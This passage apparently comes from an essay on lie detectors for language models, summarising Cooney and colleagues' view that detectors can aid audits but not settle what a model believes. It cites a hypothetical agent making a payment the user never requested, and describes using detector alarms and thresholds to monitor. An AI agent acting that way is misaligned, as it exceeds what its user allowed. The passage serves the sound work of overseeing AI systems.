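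Cooney and colleagues consider it plausible that lie detectors can contribute to an audit alongside other tools, which is the weak hope. They consider the strong hope, that detectors can support confident claims about what a model believes, well out of reach. On that view, an operator can use an alarm to decide which conversations to examine first. If the operator finds a payment that the user never requested, that is reason enough to stop the agent. If the operator finds that the model was obeying a rule about card numbers, the conversation can be added to the harmless examples used to set the next threshold.
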